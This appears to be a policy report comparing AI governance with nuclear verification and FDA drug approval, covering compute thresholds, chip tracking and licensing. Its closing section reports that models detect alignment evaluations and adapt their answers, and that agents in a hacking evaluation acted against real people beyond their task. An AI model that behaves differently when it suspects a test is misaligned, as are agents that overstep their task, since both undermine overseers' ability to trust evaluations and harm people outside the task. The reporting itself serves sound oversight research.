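| 3× | Gundlach and colleagues | 3,200 | 5 MW |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 290 | 450 kW |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 12 | 18 kW |
| 60× | MIRI | 8 | 13 kW |

The best guess is that the project would fit in an ordinary office building after two years. After three, it would draw less than 100 kilowatts, the power used by a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. By then, the chips would be about as hard to find as the small secret plants that nuclear inspectors tend to miss.

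The high estimates deserve some scepticism. Few developers publish how much compute they use, so researchers often fit their trends to a handful of models. Epoch AI's researcher also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain and attributes much of it to better training data. Some of this data comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A developer that relies on distillation needs access to a stronger model, so governments could control that access as well as chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tighter controls on both in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

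There is also evidence that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison the same researcher describes, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds generally, a group with a few hundred chips will fall behind the table's predictions.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have occupied 145,000 of the chips in this example for 100 days. An inspectorate could therefore keep monitoring the most advanced projects while other developers reproduced older capabilities undetected. Such monitoring would suit an agreement to slow frontier development much better than one to permanently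 prevent anyone from having a particular capability.

### Why there is no significant quantity of compute

The IAEA can set a fixed "significant quantity" of plutonium because the amount needed for a weapon changes slowly, if at all. Even critics of the figure think it is only about eight times too high. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a limit on training compute would be ten times too high after one year.

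A regulator would have to lower the compute threshold each year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to avoid having too many models to oversee. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The regulator would therefore have to choose between covering the most powerful models of the day and covering every model that could do a particular kind of harm.

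Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes the country's position in the world. AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, so no single amount of it has the same effect. They say a breakthrough to superintelligence might be an exception, but consider the concept unproven.

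Belfield reasonably suggests using compute only to decide which projects deserve a closer look. Regulators would then test those projects' models. A rough compute threshold is good enough for this purpose if someone revises it regularly, but it is much less suitable as the legal line between permitted and forbidden models.

### Capability that does not come from a large training run

A developer may not need a training run if it can copy a finished model. Many capable models are public, and a thief might take the weights of others. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will have far less reason to stockpile controlled chips. The usual reply, that a copy does not give its owner the capabilities of future models, is true but matters little if the copied model is already dangerous. To prevent theft, Belfield would require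 developers to protect their weights better as their models became more capable, though no level of security helps once a developer has published the weights on purpose. When he wrote in 2024, no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

Extra computation after training can also replace some of the training. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model must answer in one attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts. In the arithmetic above, that reduces the number of chips needed from 29,000 to 290 without any improvement in algorithms. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in President Biden's revoked order on AI counted only the computation used in training.

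Running a model also takes chips, and running thousands of agents at once takes a lot of them. The number of chips a small group has therefore still limits what it can do with a stolen model. This limit is weakening because each chip can support more agents than before. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The limit also doesn't apply to models small enough to run on a laptop, which Ansari treats as outside the reach of controls on commercial providers.

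### Scattered chips and rented chips

A developer that wanted to avoid attention could spread its training over many sites. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* mentions training across more clusters as one way for companies to keep scaling up. If the developer divided the 29,000 chips among 29 buildings, each would draw about 1.6 megawatts and would not stand out in a satellite image. But it would still have to buy or rent all the chips, so sales records would be the best defence against this, especially alongside Belfield's chip registry.

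Rented chips are harder to deal with because the owner and the user are different companies. This arrangement is normal in the industry. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

American export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. US officials could have known the location of every chip in such a data centre without learning that a Chinese company was training a model on them.

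The rule is meant to make up for this by regulating use as well as location. That is feasible because a data centre's operator knows who pays the bills and how much computing each customer uses. Ansari cites proposals to make cloud companies keep such records for regulators. A customer could still hide its identity by using a front company. In early December the rule was only about two weeks old, so there was no evidence yet of how well officials could enforce it.

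Horowitz and Kahn doubt that export controls in general can do more than delay competitors' efforts to catch up, and they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. If they are right, controlling chips can slow a leading developer but not stop it.

Export controls would also be an awkward foundation for an international agency. The IAEA could offer countries help with nuclear power in return for inspections, whereas the United States now withholds chips from China, the country whose cooperation an AI agency would need most. It could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but that would help its main competitor build more powerful models.

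### How many actors there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American, so a full list would also include the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. In 2024, Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, a range that still looks about right.

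Only a few governments would need to agree, too. The United States and China would have to accept inspectors, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan have important parts of the chip supply chain. An agreement among these five would cover most frontier AI development. It might be easier to negotiate than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which needed the consent of most of the world, but each of the five would have more power to wreck it.

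It is less certain that the numbers will stay small. OpenAI noted in its 2023 proposal that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of actors was "rapidly increasing". It used these trends to argue that nobody could safely stop the technology, but they also weaken the case for the agency it proposed.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ownership of chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's 2025 projection also suggests that the group of largest models will remain small, with about 11 models in 2030 using more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, though its scenarios ranged from 3 to 56. But Epoch expected 200 or more models to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

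Chip production may change more. Horowitz and Kahn think the present concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make what they cannot buy. Huawei, one of the five chip designers that You et al. track, is already Chinese. If China builds its own complete supply chain, an inspectorate will need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's records.

The number of AI chips is growing quickly. chipbriefing, in *Weekly*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that data centres contain about 20 million AI chips and that the total will reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. IAEA inspectors have never had to track such rapid growth in the world's plutonium.

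### How far verification has got

Baker's 2023 study is useful on how nuclear verification developed, but there is newer work on chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and Reuel, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to design special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

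A year later, that work was still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that is developing basic components and pilot systems. Amodo, which builds verification tools, wants an owner to be able to prove, for example, that certain chips are running models and not training them, or that a company is using the same model that passed a safety test. It is still asking companies and governments which of these claims matter most. In August 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

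The proposal in AI Frontiers would not require waiting for this hardware. According to the proposal, tools that protect a company's secrets are not yet reliable against a government determined to cheat, because it might extract a chip's cryptographic keys or use a laser to alter its data. Instead, American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to each other's AI companies and could read their internal messages, code and records of computer use. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips companies had declared, and then checking satellite images and electricity use.

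This proposal is technically the most convincing because it addresses what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Its weakness is the access it requires. AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little, since spies can already steal most of their secrets, and that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections are a better precedent than the IAEA for two rivals who must inspect each other. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, while reading a company's code and messages would teach them how to build its models. Governments are also trying hard to protect these secrets, which suggests they don't think the secrets are already lost.

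Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### Nuclear tools that need no radioactive material

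AI chips' lack of radiation matters less than it might seem. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She judges the equivalents by their technical complexity, whether they need international cooperation, who would be willing to use them and how soon they could start. None of the three she discusses in detail depends on detecting radiation. She takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI.

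| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, which analysts check and correct | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a country must declare | Developers publish incidents, audits and results of adversarial testing | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

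Krawec rates the database highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version searches the web automatically and adds new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. Epoch AI's public records of data centres and chip imports already do part of this job for AI.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. By her account, the IAEA's system works because analysts compare public information with what countries declare and what inspectors find. Analysts using a database for AI would have few official declarations and no inspectors' findings to compare it with. The database might reveal an undeclared data centre, but not what the chips inside were doing.

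Developers could also supply information voluntarily. Many already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could persuade them to disclose more. But a company breaking an agreement would be the least likely to volunteer evidence of it.

The hardware list would be the most useful of the three for enforcing a limit on training, because inspectors could compare it with sales records and count the chips on site. Krawec gives it a low rating mainly because no international body has the authority to demand it. Data centre operators presumably know what hardware they have, so the main difficulty is getting governments to make them hand over the list.

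## The drug disasters behind FDA premarket approval

The FDA decides whether a drug is safe to sell, which an inspectorate that counted AI chips would not do for finished models. Congress gave the FDA this power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug had killed or maimed people.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments without testing it for toxicity.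 This was legal because no law required safety tests on new drugs.

On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the cause and issued a public warning. The FDA then sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Some doctors were afraid to admit what they had prescribed. One in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, when four had.

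The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, which estimates that the search saved as many as 4,000 lives. Patients had drunk only about 6 of the 240 gallons that Massengill made. At the same number of deaths per gallon, all 240 gallons would have killed about 4,200 people.

The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. But it could seize this one for its misleading name, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and Massengill's contained none. Ballentine notes that if the company had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal means of recovering it.

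### The safety filing of 1938

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to include the company's safety tests, the drug's full composition, a description of how the company made it, and the proposed labelling (text of the Act at Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018).

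The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the government acted first. The government could postpone the date to as late as 180 days after filing, or refuse the application, for instance because the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. The company therefore had to produce the evidence, but it could start selling without anyone's permission if officials did nothing for 60 days.

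### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in late 1957. The drug also relieved morning sickness, and companies sold it in 46 countries, advertising it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked it to a surge in babies born without arms, their hands attached directly to their shoulders. The drug caused these defects only if the mother took it between about days 35 and 49 of pregnancy, when the limbs form, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

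Thalidomide's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. If she had not acted within 60 days, the drug would have gone on sale.

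The FDA was concerned about nerve damage in adults, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*. Kelsey's caution kept thalidomide off the market before anyone knew it caused birth defects. The company withdrew its application once the birth defects became clear, Global Health NOW reports. The United States still had about 17 cases. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* explains that many doctors had handed out "investigative samples" and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

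### The two changes of 1962

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law that October, changed the rules so that a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA explicitly approves it, however long that takes. Within 180 days, the FDA must either approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether the drug can be approved.

The amendments also made companies prove that a drug works. They require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients. A controlled study compares people who take the drug with similar people who do not. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway.

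| | Before 1938 | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show before selling | Nothing | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and effective |
| If the FDA does not act | The company may sell at once | The company may sell after 60 days | The company may not sell |
| Use in research before approval | No federal conditions | Companies may supply qualified experts | The FDA may first require animal tests; patients must normally consent |
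| After sale begins | The FDA can seize a mislabelled or adulterated drug | The FDA can also suspend a drug that proves unsafe | The company must also keep records and report problems |

### How far the disasters caused the laws

In both cases Congress already had a reform bill before it when the disaster became news.

David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first of the bills that led to the 1938 Act, described its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced that bill in June 1933, and Congress took five years and a day to agree on a final text. Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass, but he considered the elixir "directly responsible" for the requirement to file safety evidence before selling a new drug. The original drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations after the event,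 as instructed, and Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impracticable. He wrote that the poisonings might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, although the FDA would have had better legal grounds to seize the product.

The disaster did much less to advance the rest of the bill. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on insecticide residues, fought until the last weeks for a stronger right to challenge the FDA's rules in court. The FDA also failed to win control over drug advertising. By contrast, Copeland's separate bill on new drugs passed the Senate without debate.

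According to the FDA's own history, a public outcry pushed the whole law through Congress. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter doubts that the outcry was spontaneous. A former FDA employee's summary of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) in the magazine Asterisk says that the poisonings received limited news coverage until a government report drew attention to the death of a young girl, and that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how the public understood the disaster. The government report presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. Cavers's evidence on the press fits Carpenter's view. He could find only one front-page *New York Times* story on the bill in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

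The 1962 law began as an attempt to make drugs cheaper. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and marketing for more than two years, but his bill did not have enough support. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked it to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October. By then Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

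Thalidomide therefore explains why Congress passed a law in 1962 much better than it explains what the law required. The drug was an effective sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it. The safety review that delayed it had been required since 1938. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the birth defects came to light, and argues that the agency might eventually have approved it, even under the 1962 rules. That is possible, but a year's delay was enough for the birth defects to come to light before the drug was approved.

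### The dispute over results

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of the losses caused by the 1962 amendments. He counted an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients in 1951–62, but only 16 a year in 1963–70. Screening out useless drugs should have lowered the share of new drugs that were ineffective. Peltzman found no such drop, which implied that the law was keeping out good and bad drugs alike.

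According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, he also found that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug and that weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year. He estimated the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Other critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached patients in Europe before the FDA approved them. According to a Cato Institute paper, the cost of developing a drug had reached about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times what it was in the early 1960s. That increase is far larger than the doubling Peltzman attributed to the amendments, so either the estimates are unreliable or much of the increase had other causes.

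Peltzman's figures also give some reason to doubt that the law caused the whole decline. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ingredients, had already fallen from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. But drugs with new active ingredients, which matter more to patients, had been increasing slightly until 1962. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, concluded that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of developing drugs.

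Peltzman's account of the benefits is easier to criticise. A comparison of new drugs before and after the 1962 law leaves out the ineffective drugs already on sale that the FDA removed after it passed. The law's requirement for controlled studies also helped to make randomised trials standard practice, so doctors learned more about the drugs they prescribed. That knowledge has value, though it would be hard to estimate in dollars.

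Any such estimate has to weigh the harm from approving bad drugs against the deaths from delaying good ones. Journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug, but nobody can say which patients a delayed drug would have saved. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, there was no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily, partly because the answer depends on people's values. The essay also described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to attempts at measurement.

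The drug lag has since disappeared. AIDS and cancer patients pressed the FDA for faster access in the 1980s, and in 1992 the agency began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The former employee writing in Asterisk reports that the FDA has been the world's fastest reviewer in recent years. Both 1962 rules remained in force, so much of the old delay probably came from a shortage of staff and the agency's habits. But faster reviews do not help with drugs that companies never develop because the trials cost too much, which was a large part of Peltzman's complaint. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, supports his view that delay does harm, finding that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

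Peltzman criticizes the 1962 rules, but his criticism does little to weaken the case for the 1938 safety filing requirement, which had already kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies.

### What premarket approval depended on

The FDA's system relied on several facts about drugs, which a licensing scheme for AI would need to match or replace.

A drug has to stay the same after the regulator has judged it, so the 1938 law required applications to state the drug's full composition and method of manufacture. Sulfanilamide tablets were safe, but the drug was deadly when dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. Changing only the solvent had created a different product that needed new tests.

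It also needs a defined use. By law, a company must show that a drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label, but not that it is safe for everyone in all circumstances. A dose of thalidomide that helped a man sleep could maim an embryo, so evidence that the drug was safe in one use did not establish that it was safe in the other.

When a drug causes harm, someone has to trace the harm back to it. This was fairly easy in 1937, because the victims had all taken the same new product and their kidneys had failed in the same way. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before Lenz identified it as the cause of birth defects, even though the defects were conspicuous and otherwise rare. The link is harder to detect when a drug causes more cases of a common illness. In 2004 the FDA faced criticism for reacting slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx was causing heart attacks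 and strokes.

Tests before sale must also predict harm, and drug tests have done so only in part. A few simple animal experiments, or a look at the medical journals, would have exposed the elixir. But thalidomide had passed its tests in rodents, and *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that it does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. That article dismisses the 1938 and 1962 testing rules as "crisis-driven regulatory panic". This goes too far, since animal tests would have prevented the first disaster and the 1962 law also demands studies in patients. But a regulator can follow the rules carefully and still miss a drug's worst effect, so it matters that companies must report problems after approval and that the FDA can withdraw a drug.

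Finally, the company has to keep the product out of use until it receives permission. Richardson-Merrell never received permission to sell thalidomide, but American doctors gave patients samples of it anyway. Before 1962, a company could freely supply an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as it labelled the drug as experimental.

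## Proposals for an FDA for AI

An "FDA for AI" would require developers of frontier models to satisfy a regulator before release, as American drug companies have had to do since 1962. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for this in 2023, and others have proposed licences for developing models, deploying them or running large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complained that most of this debate had relied on "vague metaphors". Carpenter is the historian of the FDA, and the paper describes the parts of the agency's system before asking whether frontier AI suits it.

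### A test and a licence that depends on it

Carpenter and Ezell call the system *approval regulation*. A regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it.

The tests and the licence strengthen each other. A company follows the regulator's testing rules because it cannot sell the product without acceptable results. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a company with a best-selling drug wants to keep the FDA's good opinion for the next one.

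Several milder arrangements share some of these features, but they leave the decision on release to the company.

| Arrangement | What the company does | Who decides on release | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | Runs required tests and waits for a decision | The regulator | Marcus's proposal |
| Registration and reporting | Tells the government about a model or its test results | The company | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked |
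| Voluntary testing | Lets officials test a model if it wishes | The company | Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Audit | Lets outsiders check its safety practices | The company, unless a law attaches a penalty | Auditors that six companies agreed in 2026 to hire |
| Liability | Pays for harm if a court holds it responsible | The company | California's suit against OpenAI |

An approval requirement also differs from the power to suspend a model, which the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary. To suspend a model, officials have to discover the danger and act on it, whereas a model that needs approval stays off the market if they do nothing.

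### The arguments over licensing

The best argument for a licence is that some harms are too large to put right afterwards. A court can order a developer to pay damages, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. The company also gains from an early release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has reason to accept weaker evidence of safety than the public would. *Certified Safe* (2024) asks governments to seriously consider approval regulation and lists the work they would need to do first. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

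The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the AI Now Institute in New York borrow functions from the FDA but don't propose copying the whole agency. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, considers approval for both the company that builds a model and the companies that deploy it. AI Now's 2024 report puts more weight on the information that companies must produce under the FDA's rules. A US advisory committee has called for a system modelled on the FDA's side-effect reporting to collect reports of harm from AI.

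Officials can collect reports of harm even if no test before release could have predicted it. But the FDA gets such detailed information largely because companies need its permission to sell their products. A regulator that required the same information but could not block sales would probably receive less of it, unless the law punished companies for withholding it.

Opponents argue, as Peltzman did about drugs, that delay harms people whom nobody counts. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them, so holding it back leaves some systems exposed for longer. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs.

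METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much a review delay might matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a frontier model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, and their length is the time a skilled person would take. At that rate, the length would grow by about 21 per cent during a 30-day review and 77 per cent during a 90-day one, and would more than triple during the 180 days that the 1962 law gave the FDA to consider a drug.

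A 90-day review would delay each model by 90 days, but it need not slow progress, because developers can work on the next model in the meantime. A competitor whose government requires no review would still gain a 90-day lead, which is the basis of the argument about China. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the required experiments, not the regulator's decision. Long, expensive tests could therefore do more harm than the wait, especially to small developers.

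Another objection, from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over what its models may output. Drug regulation also carries the risk of extracted concessions, but AI models, unlike drugs, can output opinions that a government may want to control.

### Where AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell go through the conditions that make approval work for medicines and find that AI meets few of them fully.

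The proposals begin with what the regulator would approve. For a drug, this is mainly the molecule, which is the same for every patient. A developer or customer can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new software, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. OpenAI's experiment after the July breach showed that the same model can attack other systems far more often with one set of instructions and software than with another. An approval would therefore have to cover the model together with its software, much as the FDA has to consider a drug together with its solvent.

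Frequent changes to AI models also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a report about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

The difficulty is smaller for AI with a single purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined use, and a company can compare the program's answers with the correct diagnoses. Nobody can list the correct answers to everything people ask of a general-purpose model.

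The company that builds an AI model is often not the one that offers it to the public. The company offering it may raise or lower the risk through choices such as how closely to monitor users, but it usually lacks the developer's expertise and access to the model. In medicine, doctors and pharmacists control much of what happens after approval, and they answer to professional bodies and the courts. AI has no equivalent profession, but it has few leading developers, which makes them easier to supervise.

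Carpenter and Ezell particularly emphasize uncertainty about harms. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly what it leads to, so a trial can estimate how likely it is. With AI, regulators may be able to list a danger without being able to estimate its likelihood, and there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Experts who attack a model to find its dangers, a practice called *red-teaming*, tend to try the attacks they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

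Regulators also have to know that a company ran the tests and reported them honestly. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all see parts of a trial. Bank supervision is stricter still, with more than 60,000 examiners in American government agencies as of 2022. AI developers keep much less consistent records, and most of their testing happens on their own computers. But in October Anthropic showed METR evidence that it would not let METR publish, much as drug companies routinely show the FDA their trade secrets. A law could give an AI regulator the same access.

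Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need permission for some activities long before release, such as a large training run. They ask this because an unreleased model, unlike a drug that failed its trials and sits on a shelf, is still dangerous if someone steals its weights or its developer runs it carelessly.

Harm from a model can also cross borders. If Belgium approves a bad drug, the victims are mostly patients in Belgium, but a model released under lax rules can attack computers anywhere. Countries would therefore need more uniform rules for AI than for medicines, or developers could move to wherever the rules were weakest. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European countries once had looser rules than the United States but, Carpenter and Ezell report, moved towards the American standard.

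Finally, officials must be able to find developers who never apply for a licence. Better algorithms keep making older capabilities cheaper to reproduce, so a licensing requirement would be easiest to enforce against the newest and most expensive models.

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles. They do not think either is permanent, and they expect approval to become more workable if the industry stays concentrated, governments or computing suppliers can detect large projects, and researchers agree on standard tests. In the meantime, registration and incident reports could supply some of the missing knowledge. The FDA developed in a similar way. The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let officials remove bad medicines from sale but not block them beforehand.

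The FDA also learned to accept indirect measures. It now approves many drugs because they shrink tumours or lower blood sugar, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI tests are mostly indirect too, for instance measuring whether a model can break into a practice network, but they lack a long record linking their results to real-world harm.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may fail with AI because the worst harms might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Congress was able to pass a better law after 105 deaths in 1937. Supporters of licensing think such a correction might not be possible with AI, and this is their best reply to those who would rather wait for better tests.

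### Whether tests of AI still predict its behaviour

In one respect, AI ought to be much easier to test than a drug, because a developer can run a model millions of times. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no case of a side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tests with no failures. If a model runs three million times without a failure, the same formula gives an upper limit of one in a million.

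The formula assumes that the model behaves in testing as it does in use, and there are now good reasons to doubt this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before developers release them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

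A cautious regulator might count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. That would leave 120,000 of the three million runs and raise the upper limit on the failure rate from one in a million to one in 40,000. This limit is too pessimistic if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. It could also be too optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without writing this down. By contrast, a patient in a drug trial may guess that the pill is real, but being observed does not improve how the liver responds to it.

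OpenAI has reported the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and while its staff use them, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These checks give a regulator more evidence than a single examination would, though AISI also found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

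Measuring what a model can do has also become harder. The best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues, up from about one hour in March 2025. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can't show how much more the model can do, so testers have to keep inventing harder tasks and paying people to attempt them for comparison.

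In March, METR (2026) explained that its results had become more sensitive to how researchers analysed them as models approached the limit of its older tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by as much as 20 per cent, which equals about five weeks of progress at the current pace. A regulator could allow for an error of that size, but it would have more difficulty assessing abilities on tasks that have no clear right answer. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers marked these designs by hand, which is slow, and different experts may disagree.

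The evidence from 2026 counts most against relying on a single check before sale. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so the company would not have applied for a licence to sell the model, and no regulator would have examined it.

A regulator's own tests can also do harm. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. An approval agency would have to run many more tests of this kind and would need correspondingly stronger security.

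Developers also benefit from their models before selling them. The FDA's veto is so effective because a drug company earns nothing from a pill it is not allowed to sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. METR's October assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. A developer that expected gains on that scale might tolerate a long wait for a licence to sell, and would use the model internally in the meantime.

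### Approval in stages, and monitoring after release

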